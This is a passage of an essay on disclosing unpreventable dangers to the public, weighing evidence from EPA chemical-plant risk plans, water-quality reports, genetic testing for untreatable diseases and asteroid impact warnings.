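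Neighbours can use this estimate to learn whether a release could reach them, but an attacker could also use it to find the plants where a release would kill the most people. Withholding technical details, such as which valve is weak, would not solve this problem, because part of the risk comes from the figure that neighbours most need. When EPA planned to put the scenarios on the internet, Congress restricted access to them by law in 1999, and they are now available mainly in federal reading rooms.

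EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* sets out the rules for visitors, who must show photo identification and may take notes but not make copies. They can see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, and for every plant that could affect the area covered by their own planning committee. Some states have no reading room. At ten plants a month, one person would need more than eight years to look up a thousand plants, so the limit makes it hard for an attacker to pick the deadliest target, and also for a journalist or a residents' group to show that a local plant is unusually dangerous.

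EPA also offers an online service, the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, where people can check whether an accident at one of these plants could affect a particular address. It is a good example of warning people that a danger exists without giving the details. Residents learn the most important fact, but an attacker would have to check a great many addresses to learn much about which plant to choose.

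### Who may see the rest of the plan

The 1999 law restricted only the worst-case information. EPA has changed its mind several times about the rest, which includes the names of the chemicals and the plant's accident history.

| EPA rule | Who could get the information | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone | By asking the plant, which had 45 days to reply |
| 2019 | Nobody had a right to get it from the plant | EPA repealed the 2017 right |
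| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | By asking the plant |
| 2026 proposal | Anyone | From an EPA website, searchable by county or plant name |

EPA chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic releases are no longer than that. The 2024 rule therefore follows the exposure criterion closely. But it leaves out people who live more than six miles away and could be exposed in the other 10% of cases. It also does not give the neighbours the worst-case scenarios, which people can still see only in the reading rooms.

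When EPA issued the 2024 rule, it opened a website, the RMP Public Data Tool, where anyone could see most of the unrestricted information. The agency removed it in April 2025. According to the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, corporate interests had pressed for its removal. In February 2026 EPA proposed to bring the site back without its map. It also proposed to repeal the neighbours' right to ask plants for information directly and a requirement to provide the information in several languages. EPA estimated that the 2024 information-sharing requirements would cost plants $12.8 million a year.

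In July 2026 EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the site as offline and the new rule as unfinished. The 2024 rule therefore still stood, but EPA intended to repeal much of it. In a comment on the proposal, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) objects that people had to comment on changes to a website they could no longer use. The objection is serious if informing people is partly meant to give them a say.

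### The evidence about attackers

The case for secrecy rests largely on an April 2000 Justice Department assessment, which found that collecting already public information in one place helps criminals choose targets. EPA relied on it in 2019, arguing that the 2017 rule had given too little weight to security. In 2024 the agency cited studies which found that public information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and that since the 1970s nobody had deliberately attacked the industries now covered. EDGI argues that EPA has still not shown why security requires the limits it now proposes.

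The lack of attacks is reassuring about the information that was already public, but less so about the worst-case scenarios, which have been hard to obtain for most of that time. It also doesn't rule out a small added chance of a very large attack, like the 0.1 percentage points in the earlier invented example.

Taking the website down probably did little to stop a determined attacker. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that volunteers built their own database of the plans, which the *Houston Chronicle* later preserved. Campaigners now run a map showing the plants and their distance from schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. An attacker would search for these copies, but a resident who has never heard of the plant has no reason to, so removing the official site may keep the information from more neighbours than attackers.

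The information is also useful to people who cannot influence a plant. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 incidents that companies have reported since 2004 at plants covered by the programme. The incidents killed 113 people and forced about 764,000 to evacuate or shelter indoors. People who already know what a nearby plant stores and how it will alert them should be better able to evacuate or take shelter.

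### Mailing reports to water customers

Some of the best evidence that informing the public changes what operators do comes from water suppliers in the United States. In 1996 Congress required them to report to their customers every year on contaminants in the water and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households, but smaller ones did not.

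*The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), by the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It compared how violations changed at larger and smaller suppliers once the reports began. Before 1998, a large supplier in the state had a violation about once every two years (Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*). Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44%, to roughly one every three years, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

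These customers could do little on their own to change what their supplier did. They could not switch to another supplier, and buying bottled water would hardly affect the supplier's sales because people drink such a small share of the water they use. The suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so they learned nothing new by compiling the figures for customers. Bennear and Olmstead concluded that political pressure was the most likely explanation. Suppliers had either heard complaints from their customers or expected to.

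They became less sure of this after a later national study. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used data on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report, at least in a local newspaper, with similar ones that only had to provide it on request. Publication reduced health violations by about one a year for every 25 suppliers, a third of the average. The effect lasted through the four years of data after the rule began.

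But mailing the report had no consistent extra effect, and suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues now think operators most likely learned to run their systems better. They also report that the effect was no longer detectable in one test that left out suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so larger suppliers may account for much of it.

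Suppliers had been reporting the same violations to regulators for years before 1998, when they also had to start telling the public. This suggests that they didn't improve only because they had to write a report, which would have weakened the case for telling the public. A manager might fix a treatment problem to avoid having to describe it to the whole town, even if few people would have complained. This would also explain why suppliers in richer and poorer areas responded alike. The study does not show whether this or learning explains the improvement, but either way the legal duty to tell the public seems to have reduced violations.

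### Share prices and refineries

The Toxics Release Inventory looked like an even greater success. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day in 1989 when EPA first released the figures. If investors cared about the figures, managers had a financial reason to improve them, which may explain the drop in reported releases.

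Bui found a flaw in this kind of study. EPA released all the figures at once, so an unrelated event that day could have pushed down the shares of many industrial companies together. Coincidence would be a less likely explanation if each company had published its bad news on a different day and its shares had fallen that day. When Bui allowed for the shared release date in a study of oil companies, the apparent effect on their shares was no longer significant.

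Bui also concluded that ordinary regulation of other pollutants was probably the main reason refineries had become cleaner. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Publicity may have contributed, most likely because state and local governments used the figures to set stricter rules. Refineries in states with their own targets for cutting toxic releases had significantly lower releases for their size. If Bui is right, publishing the data worked partly by informing officials, who could have received the same figures privately. But they might have done less with the figures if voters had not been able to see them.

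The size of the fall is also uncertain because companies report their own releases, the first year's figures are unreliable, and there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

Operators can also improve their figures without making anyone safer. In *Sampling out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead studied bacteria testing by more than 500 Massachusetts water suppliers. Under the rule then in force, a larger supplier broke the limit if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 50 was at 6%, but ten more clean samples would bring it to exactly 5%, leaving no violation to report. The study found that suppliers were taking extra samples in this way, and that many more violations would otherwise have been recorded. It does not show that the reports to customers caused this, since the incentive existed before them. But some of the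 measured improvement in water quality could have come from better sampling tactics.

### When neighbours have power as a group

These studies and the Bhopal disaster suggest that informing people is more likely to help them act together when they can tell who is responsible. A household knows which company supplies its water, and the inventory lists releases plant by plant. By contrast, no single driver is to blame for a city's car exhaust.

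People also need to be able to interpret the figures they receive. A report that a plant released 20 tonnes of solvent is hard to judge without knowing what other plants released, or what the same plant released last year. Bui describes research on the chemical industry suggesting that investors learned to compare companies as inventory figures came out each year. The water reports do worse in this respect. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* analysed 268 of them and found that suppliers of every size communicated risk badly. Larger suppliers will have to send the reports twice a year from January 2027, according to MassDEP, the Massachusetts environmental agency, but sending them more often will not in itself make them clearer.

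Someone must also have the power to make the operator change and be open to pressure to use it. Rajkumar Keswani, a journalist in Bhopal, published articles from 1982 onwards warning of a disaster at the plant, but the authorities did not act on them. In the United States, neighbours can go to a regulator, a court or a city council, and about half of the water suppliers in the national study were publicly owned. Newspapers can make it harder for these bodies to ignore complaints. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants in the inventory and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

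Finally, people need time to organise. The inventory and the water reports deal with problems that last for years, so a three-year campaign can still do a lot of good. But individuals may act only if they are warned quickly. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* reports a study of less severe water violations in North Carolina. When suppliers notified households within a day, sales of bottled water rose by 40% on average, but later notices had no effect. An annual report therefore cannot replace an urgent notice, even if it does more to improve the supplier's conduct.

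### Do better-off communities benefit more?

Using this kind of information takes time, education and often money for a lawyer. Critics of disclosure therefore worry that it mainly helps people who are already well protected. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that give some support to this worry. After a programme in India began rating pulp and paper mills on their pollution, large mills in richer areas cut their pollution more than those in poorer areas. In the United States, people's response to warnings about mercury in fish varied with their education and how much they read newspapers.

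Their own study found no such difference for water suppliers. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they had income and race data only for whole counties, and a county may contain both a rich suburb and a poor town with separate suppliers. Poor and minority communities also have more than their share of water violations. Even if the reports reduced violations by the same proportion everywhere, that inequality would remain.

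Unequal use of information is a poor reason to withhold it from everyone, since poorer neighbours would then have neither the information nor the benefit of other people's complaints. When richer and poorer people share a water supplier, a lawsuit by the richer ones improves the water for all of them. But publicity may help one community at another's expense when they compete for the same repairs. Suppose a company owns two plants with equally worn valves and can afford to replace only one this year. If the neighbours of one plant include several lawyers and the neighbours of the other work night shifts, publicity may affect which valve the company replaces without increasing the number it replaces. An inspector who can order both repairs would protect the second group better than a website would, but only if the inspector does the job. If the inspector doesn't, the second group is unlikely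 to find out unless someone has told them about the valve.

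## Untreatable disease: telling people what they cannot prevent

People with an untreatable inherited disease cannot prevent the harm they face. This makes them more like the airline passenger than the neighbours of a chemical plant, who may be able to make its owner replace a valve. Doctors have had to decide for centuries whether to tell such patients about their disease, and researchers have measured some of the effects of telling them.

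### When doctors told the family instead

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors in Chicago. About 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital for *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell. Doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply, but even if everyone who didn't reply was against telling, about 37% of the 699 would have been in favour, compared with roughly 10% in Oken's survey.

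The public was less opposed to telling patients than Oken's doctors were. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites American surveys from 1948, 1955 and 1962 that asked whether a doctor who finds cancer should tell the patient. In each survey, between 60% and 64% gave a clear yes.

Doctors who kept the diagnosis from a patient usually told a relative, who could arrange care and make decisions. This follows the capacity criterion, and some doctors still do it. In a survey of cancer doctors in a developed Asian country, described in *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, 54% would tell an older patient's family first and only 9% would tell the patient alone. The most common reason for not telling the patient, which 84% chose, was that the family did not want it, so relatives who are told first can decide whether the patient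 is told.

Some patients prefer to have their families handle medical information and decisions. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than other Americans in the study to want the family to make medical decisions. It suggests that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information themselves or leave it to their families.

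Several things probably contributed to the change among American doctors. CancerNetwork describes a shift towards shared decisions, in which a doctor has to consider the patient's goals as well as what is medically best. Novack's doctors gave more weight to their training than Oken's had. Cancer treatment was also improving, so patients had more to decide. To the extent that better treatment explains the change, the change is not evidence that doctors had come to favour telling people who can do nothing.

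Both groups of doctors said they relied mainly on clinical experience, although they had reached opposite conclusions. But a doctor who never tells patients cannot see how they would have reacted to the news. Novack and colleagues complained that doctors still relied on personal conviction instead of well-designed studies.

### An experiment with Alzheimer's risk

The ε4 variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but does not make it certain. In the early 2000s doctors had no way to prevent the disease, and experts advised against testing healthy people, largely because they feared the emotional effects. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial called REVEAL, which tested whether that fear was justified.

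The trial enrolled 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They attended a group session, where they heard that the test had no medical benefit, and then met a genetic counsellor and gave blood. The researchers randomly chose 111 of them to learn their APOE result. The other 51 learned only the general risk for people with an affected parent. Over the next year everyone filled in questionnaires on anxiety, depression and distress about the test.

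| Average over the year | Range of scale | Told their result | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0–63 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression | 0–60 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test | 0–75 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

The researchers thought a difference of 5 points would matter clinically, and every difference in the table is less than 1.

These averages combine people who got good news with people who got bad news. People told they carried ε4 averaged 8.5 for distress, and those told they did not averaged 4.8. Carriers were also more likely to report that the result had affected them badly, but no less likely to say they would take the test again. Of the people whose results were withheld, some were unhappy about it and 16% dropped out, compared with 5% of those who were told.

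The trial is good evidence that people who ask for this kind of news, and get it from a counsellor, usually cope, but it is much weaker evidence about anyone else. The researchers excluded people with high anxiety or depression scores, and among those they included, people who were more anxious beforehand were also more anxious afterwards. Participants had nearly 17 years of education on average, and about 94% were white. The trial was also too small to rule out rare, severe reactions. If one person in 200 reacted very badly, a group of 111 would probably include none of them. Everyone had come forward for a test, so the trial could not show how the news affects people who would rather not know.

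A smaller study suggests that average scores can miss some unhappiness. According to the review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, 8 of 27 carriers in that study said they felt depressed a month after hearing their result, and 4 still did after ten months. None of the non-carriers did. But in interviews with REVEAL participants, 4 of 17 carriers were relieved because they had expected an even higher risk.

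### What people did with the result

People used their APOE results even though they could not prevent the disease. Chao, Roberts and colleagues found in *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (2008) that carriers in REVEAL were more likely than non-carriers to report changing their habits in the hope of avoiding Alzheimer's. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that carriers were also more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, which can protect a family's savings.

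The same review reports that learning about a raised risk made people judge their own memory more harshly and do worse on memory tests. Questionnaires about mood would miss this harm. If a warning about memory loss makes people's memory worse, even slightly, a doctor should count that against giving it.

The APOE result has since become useful for treatment. The US drug regulator fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Both drugs modestly slow the early stages of Alzheimer's but can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, especially in people with two copies of ε4, so their labels advise testing for the variant first. Green and colleagues had predicted that more people would want the test if it predicted side effects. The approvals were for people who already had symptoms, so healthy carriers still had nothing to take. But if someone learned their result in 2002, a doctor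 could use it two decades later, which nobody could have promised at the time.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, and has no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and symptoms usually begin in middle age. Unlike the APOE test, a genetic test for Huntington's is nearly definitive, since nearly everyone with the faulty gene develops the disease if they live long enough.

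*1993–2014*, a paper on two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, reports why 120 applicants wanted to know. The most common motive, which 65% gave, was to end the uncertainty. About 48% wanted to inform their children, 43% wanted to plan their future and 42% were thinking about having children. A 25-year-old with a positive result might choose a shorter training course, save for care, or use embryo testing to avoid passing the gene on.

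Knowledge can be valuable even when it cannot change the disease. Suppose a woman at 50% risk can either work until 65 or retire early and travel. Working is worth 10 units to her if she stays healthy and 2 if she becomes ill. Retiring early is worth 7 if she stays healthy and 6 if she becomes ill. Without a test she should retire early, which is worth 6.5 on average, compared with 6 for working. With a test she can work if she will stay healthy and retire early if she will not, which is worth 8 on average, a gain of 1.5 units. But if the dread after a bad result would take away more than 3 units, she is better off not taking the test, ignoring any relief from a good result.

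Most people at risk never take the test. According to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, they worry about its effect on their children, fear a bad result, or decide they do not want to know. Even among the 120 applicants in Genoa, 50 did not complete the process. This reluctance is the best practical argument for a *right not to know*, meaning a right to refuse information about oneself. These people understand the disease better than most, often because they have watched a parent die of it, so a doctor who told them their result anyway would override a well-informed choice.

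People who refuse the test may have reasons other than not wanting to know the result. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, a survey of families in Slovakia, found that people at risk also feared stigma. Someone who avoids the test for that reason might take it if employers and neighbours behaved better. A refusal may also be temporary, so clinics let people stop the process and return years later.

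Clinics also delay the test for people who are certain they want it. *Ethics in genetic counselling* describes how some arrive convinced they have a right to it immediately, but most agree to counselling once staff explain that the test has no medical benefit and that they must give valid consent. According to the paper, it would be hard to prove that such procedures are fully justified. They do give people a chance to change their minds before they learn a result they cannot forget.

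One person's right to know can conflict with another's right not to know. If a man's maternal grandmother had Huntington's and his mother has chosen not to be tested, a positive result for him means she has the gene too. He can try to hide the result from her, but that may be difficult if he is visibly upset or suddenly changes his plans.

### Which findings to report

Laboratories now often read all of a patient's genes to explain one illness, and can find unrelated risks. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) publishes a list of genes that laboratories should check whatever the reason for the test. Patients can opt out. The list had 57 genes in 2013, according to *Medically Actionable Secondary Findings from Whole-Exome Sequencing (WES) Data*. The current version, 3.3, has 84. About 3 to 4% of people have a finding to report.

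ACMG selects genes mainly by *actionability*, meaning whether doctors have an established way to prevent the disease or make it much less harmful. In *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025), the working group weighs this benefit against the extra tests and worry that a finding can cause. It added a gene for cerebrotendinous xanthomatosis, a rare disorder, because early drug treatment can prevent serious brain damage. Neither APOE nor the gene for Huntington's is on the list.

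The group's decision about another gene, ABCD1, shows what this test can miss. Faulty versions can destroy a boy's brain, but a transplant or gene therapy may save him if doctors find the problem early. Women with one faulty copy are mostly at risk of a different condition, which causes stiffness and bladder problems, and doctors cannot slow it. The group recommends reporting faulty versions in males but not in women with one faulty copy, because it aims to leave out findings that are mostly untreatable or that matter only for having children.

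But each son of such a woman has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty copy, and a son who inherits it can be treated. If she knew she carried it, she could have her sons tested at birth. Nearly all American states now test newborns for the disease, which is a good reason to keep the list short, but some states don't test for it. The group considered whether a finding would help the woman herself and gave little weight to the people she could protect.

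*The Right to Know* objects more broadly that information about an incurable disease is crucially relevant to a person's health even if no treatment exists. It also points out that people usually defend the right not to know on grounds that imply a right to know. If respecting patients' choices means letting them refuse a result, it seems to mean letting them ask for one as well.

ACMG can reply that its list covers only what laboratories look for without a specific request. Anyone who wants a Huntington's test can still ask for one. This division is reasonable for people who know the disease runs in their family, but it does not help someone who was adopted, or whose father hid his diagnosis, because they have no reason to ask.

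Others think the list already goes too far. The European Society of Human Genetics and the Canadian College of Medical Geneticists oppose routine searches for unrelated findings, according to *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions*. One reason for caution is that researchers usually estimate a gene's danger from families with several people already ill. Lee and colleagues accept that the risk is probably lower for a healthy person with no family history, so some people will undergo years of monitoring for a disease they would never have developed.

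### Relatives who have not asked

A genetic test also reveals something about the patient's relatives, who may never have spoken to the doctor. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* notes that arguments for disclosing genetic findings often rest on a duty of easy rescue like Singer's. *When Information Can Save Lives* (2010) applies a similar duty to forensic experts who investigate a sudden death and find a heart condition that relatives may share. A phone call could get the dead person's brother to a cardiologist in time.

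The duty to warn is harder to establish when nobody can treat the disease. All the clinicians interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on policy approaches to genetic risk disclosure in families* agreed that patients must tell relatives about a condition that is both serious and actionable. They generally wanted the patient to do it, because an outsider does not know the family and might do more harm than good. The doctor's role is to explain the risk to the patient, encourage them to tell relatives and offer to help.

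American courts have disagreed about whether warning the patient is enough. In *Pate v. Threlkel* (1995), Florida's highest court held that a doctor can meet the duty to relatives this way. A New Jersey appeals court held in *Safer v. Estate of Pack* (1996) that a doctor may have to warn relatives directly. Both cases concerned cancers that doctors might have caught early. *The law of genetic privacy* notes that federal privacy rules have barred doctors since 2003 from giving relatives a patient's genetic information without consent. It adds that a duty to warn relatives might put people off testing. Justice Clark similarly argued in the Tarasoff case that a duty to warn might put people off therapy.

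Petrie-Flom Center's *Genetic testing is there a duty to warn at risk family members* (2019) argues that a patient or doctor who withholds genetic information creates a risk to the family. That seems wrong for a disease like Huntington's. The gene creates the danger, and the doctor is a bystander who has learned of it. The doctor's silence takes away the relative's chance to make decisions with that knowledge.

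In the English case *ABC v St George's*, a woman sued because doctors had not told her that her father had Huntington's disease. He had refused to let them tell her. According to Hayes (2017), in *Disclosure of confidential genetic information to relatives*, she was pregnant at the time and said she would have taken the test and ended the pregnancy if the result was positive. She later learned that she had inherited the gene.

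In 2020 Mrs Justice Yip held that doctors can have a legal duty to weigh a relative's interest in knowing against the patient's confidentiality. *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine* stresses that this is not a general duty to disclose. Doctors also need not search for relatives they have never met. The daughter lost because the judge thought the doctors' decision was reasonable and was not persuaded that the daughter would have ended the pregnancy. Still, under the ruling, knowledge of an incurable disease can matter legally to a person who cannot prevent it.

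Doctors in such cases cannot ask the relative whether she wants to know without revealing that there is bad news. She will realize it as soon as a genetics clinic calls about "something in the family."

### From one patient to a whole population

Clinics tell people one at a time, so they can inform those who want to know and spare those who do not. A public announcement reaches everyone, including people who would have refused a test and those whom the REVEAL researchers excluded as too anxious, and it comes without a counsellor. REVEAL is therefore weak evidence that the public would take bad news as calmly as the study's participants did.

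Silence also overrides the wishes of those who would want to know. Suppose 60% of a population wants to know and 40% does not, like the Americans in the cancer surveys. If only these preferences count, an announcement does more good than harm as long as each person who did not want to know loses less than 1.5 times what each of the others gains. Nobody has measured these gains and losses for a large public danger. An official who assumes that most people would rather not know may just be uncomfortable telling them, as many of Oken's doctors perhaps were.

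A staged announcement can help when the danger varies from person to person. Officials could announce that some houses stand on contaminated ground and let residents choose whether to look up their own address, much as patients can choose whether to open a test result. This does not work for a danger that everyone shares equally, because the announcement itself tells each person that they are at risk. Knowing about such a danger is also less useful for planning. A person with Huntington's disease can save for care because banks and nursing homes will still exist, but a disaster that would destroy those too leaves fewer plans worth making.

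The value of telling people also depends on how much time they have left. *Is It Worth Knowing That You Might Die Tomorrow?* finds the usual arguments for telling patients their prognosis less convincing just before death. Someone with a decade's notice can change careers, but someone with an hour's notice, roughly the airline passenger's position, may only have time to call home. If officials delay an announcement to spare people distress, those who wanted to know lose time they could have used. The others will still hear the news eventually, unless they die or the danger passes first.

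Officials who withhold a warning because nobody can act on it should set a date to reconsider, since the decision won't get a regular review unless someone arranges one. ACMG reviews its list of genes to report each year because treatments and evidence change, and a gene left off one version may belong on the next.

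## Asteroids: whether to announce an impact nobody can stop

No government has yet had to decide whether to tell everyone on Earth about a danger that nobody can escape. In 2003 the policy analyst Geoffrey Sommer argued that if an asteroid ever posed such a danger, the public would be better off not knowing. Astronomers have since dealt with a much milder case, the asteroid 2024 YR4, which for a few weeks in early 2025 seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032.

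### Sommer's argument

Sommer, who worked at RAND, was speaking at a scientific meeting in Denver. According to Amos's *Preparing for The Big One* (2003), a BBC report, he had in mind an object that nobody could intercept or escape. He saw no sense in a warning that would save no one but would harm society through panic and overreaction. "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable, then ignorance for the populace is bliss," he said. He expected officials to overreact too, and The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* quotes him on "policy-makers scurrying around" to no purpose before the impact.

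An impact whose harm nobody can reduce is the extreme case for the capacity criterion. Nobody qualifies for a warning under that criterion, and even a small drawback to issuing one is enough to rule it out.

Sommer's reason for silence applies only if the impact is known to be inevitable. But according to The Independent, he also said that high uncertainty gives officials "an opportunity to spin the problem to avoid global panic". If a threat is highly uncertain, nobody knows that the impact is inevitable.

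Sommer makes a better case in his later work, which concentrates on uncertain threats. In his dissertation for RAND's graduate school, Sommer (2004) emphasises the social costs of false alarms and complains that analysts often treat uncertain costs as zero. Morrison (2004), in *NEO News (02/27/04) Planetary Defense Part 3*, summarises a talk in which Sommer said that if false alarms reduced the world's output by even a tiny amount, the loss would far exceed the direct benefits of reducing the hazard. The world economy now produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a fall of 0.01% would be about $10 billion.

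Sommer's talk gave three ways to reduce these costs: manage the information, search for fewer asteroids, or show that people can deflect one. The dissertation tests the third, which requires no secrecy. NASA has since begun to demonstrate deflection. In September 2022, its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, as Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin recount in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026).

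But Sommer thought even a defence that did not work could be worth having. His example was the Patriot missiles that the United States sent to Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, which he said reduced fear without ever intercepting an Iraqi missile. A useless asteroid defence might also calm people, but those who believed in it would have less reason to pay for one that worked.

The dissertation also holds that people who warn of a hazard should not stand to benefit from the warning. Astronomers who search for asteroids might benefit, since public alarm could bring them money for telescopes. But almost nobody else can find asteroids, so having several teams check the figures is a more practical safeguard. The same rule should apply to people who decide against a warning, since a government that had cut spending on asteroid defence would also have a reason to keep quiet.

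### Whether nothing can be done

Kendal and colleagues think people could already stop an asteroid up to about a kilometre across, depending on its density, its speed and the length of the warning. They think stopping a ten-kilometre comet is conceivable. All the world's nuclear devices together could not stop an object the size of Ceres, which is 950 kilometres across.

Comets are more likely than asteroids to leave too little time to stop them. The asteroid scientist Clark Chapman said at the Denver meeting that astronomers do not see comets from the outer solar system until the comets reach Jupiter, and that the comets can be near Earth within months or a year. Astronomers discovered Comet NEOWISE, about five kilometres across, in March 2020, only a few months before it passed Earth.

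An impact that nobody can stop may still leave most people alive. *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Harris and colleagues, 2003), a chapter that Sommer co-wrote, estimates that an asteroid about two kilometres across could cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills a quarter of the world's population, mainly because dust blocks the sunlight and crops fail. Governments with a year's notice could store food. Sommer's argument therefore applies only to impacts so large that no preparation would help anyone, and officials would have to be very sure they faced one.

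Even a small chance of rescue can outweigh the deaths an announcement might cause. Suppose a comet will hit in six months and kill all 8 billion people, and that an announcement gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone finds a way to save them. If each person saved would live another 40 years, the announcement gains 320 million years of life on average. Rioters would have to kill 640 million people immediately to cancel that gain, since each victim would lose only six months.

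Fear is a more serious harm, because it would affect nearly everyone. Together, the world's people will live 4 billion years in those six months. If fear made that time 8% less worth living, it would cancel the gain. With a 1 in 100 chance of rescue, fear would have to make it 80% less worth living. The decision therefore depends heavily on a probability that officials could only guess at. The example also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died and whose lives would add to the gain. However, if the comet might still miss, people who died in the riots could lose decades instead of months.

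### Panic

The disaster sociologist Lee Clarke disagreed with Sommer at the same meeting. SpaceDaily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) quotes him as saying that researchers had studied earthquakes, tornadoes and plane crashes for five decades and found that "people rarely lose control". He told the BBC that the lack of panic was the main reason more people had not died when the World Trade Center collapsed. A year later, according to Morrison, Clarke urged asteroid experts to stop treating panic as an issue, especially as an excuse for withholding information.

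The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued in 1954 that people flee in panic when they think they *might* be trapped, not when they are certain there is no way out. If so, news of an inescapable impact is less likely than a fire in a crowded theatre to cause a stampede.

This research is good evidence about stampedes but weaker evidence about Sommer's other worry, overreaction. After an earthquake, help arrives from outside, and people expect to go on living beside their neighbours. Neither would be true before an extinction-level impact. People could also cause harm without panicking. An engineer at a power station might calmly decide to spend the last six months with family, and if enough engineers and lorry drivers did the same, cities would run out of electricity and food. No disaster has shown how many would stay at work. Sommer may therefore be right that the harm would be large, though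 panic would probably not be the main cause.

Clarke also had an objection that does not depend on how people behave. He said he would want to know, and "it's not up to some bureaucrat to keep that from me". Sommer could add the value of knowing to his calculation, since some people facing an untreatable disease plainly want to know for its own sake, but the calculation has no place for a right to be told, if people have one.

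### Whether officials could keep the secret

The chapter that Sommer co-wrote with Morrison and others gives a reason to doubt that they could. It lists five asteroids that had received wide publicity, and concludes that nobody can control astronomers or the media "by fiat from above". According to Secrecy News' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*, NASA refused to distribute a report on planetary defence, but it soon leaked to the B612 Foundation, which campaigns for asteroid defence. An asteroid would be harder to hide than a report, because astronomers in any country could observe it and work out its orbit.

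If the secret came out, people would learn of the impact and the deception together. Clarke warned that officials who withhold information can lose the public's trust and so ruin their own disaster plans. Losing that trust would do the most harm if the impact were survivable, because people would then need to follow instructions. If the secret held, only the few who knew could plan their last months around the impact, a much greater privilege than the one the families of the Pan Am passengers objected to.

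Merely suggesting secrecy did some damage. SpaceDaily carried a complaint from Liverpool that the remarks in Denver had caused a "crisis of credibility" and delighted conspiracy theorists. Dye (2003) reports in *The Time Is Now* that so many people were angry that Sommer stopped giving interviews.

Later that year a British government information centre publicised a possible impact in 2014 by asteroid 2003 QQ47, but soon had to downgrade the risk. A staff member defended the announcement, saying that openness should help dispel the myth that governments would hide a dangerous asteroid. spiked's *Near Earth, but far out* (2003) argued that the centre itself was the most likely source of such myths. Although frequent false alarms could well make people more suspicious, a single cover-up would confirm that governments do hide such dangers.

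### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not the world, and any impact was almost eight years away. The episode shows how astronomers now handle warnings, but the asteroid's size and the long lead time mean it does not test Sommer's extreme case. The dates come from NASA's review, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025).

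| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 27 | Three centres in the United States and Europe agreed that the chance of impact had passed 1% |
| January 28 | In the evening NASA's planetary defence office notified the agency's leaders, the emergency agency FEMA, the White House science office, the Space Force and the State Department |
| January 29 | NASA notified more US agencies and published a blog post. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the UN's space office and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies |
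| January 30 | The UN office informed member states |
| February 18 | The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% |
| February 24 | IAWN sent an all-clear |

By the time of the all-clear the chance was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

The three centres made separate calculations and compared them, which partly answers Sommer's worry that those who warn may have something to gain. They also posted the odds on public websites. On January 22, before any formal notice, a NASA official told a superior that the public might pay attention early because the data were open. The formal warnings therefore went to officials who could act, but the email explaining the danger contained no important secret, since anyone could look up the same odds.

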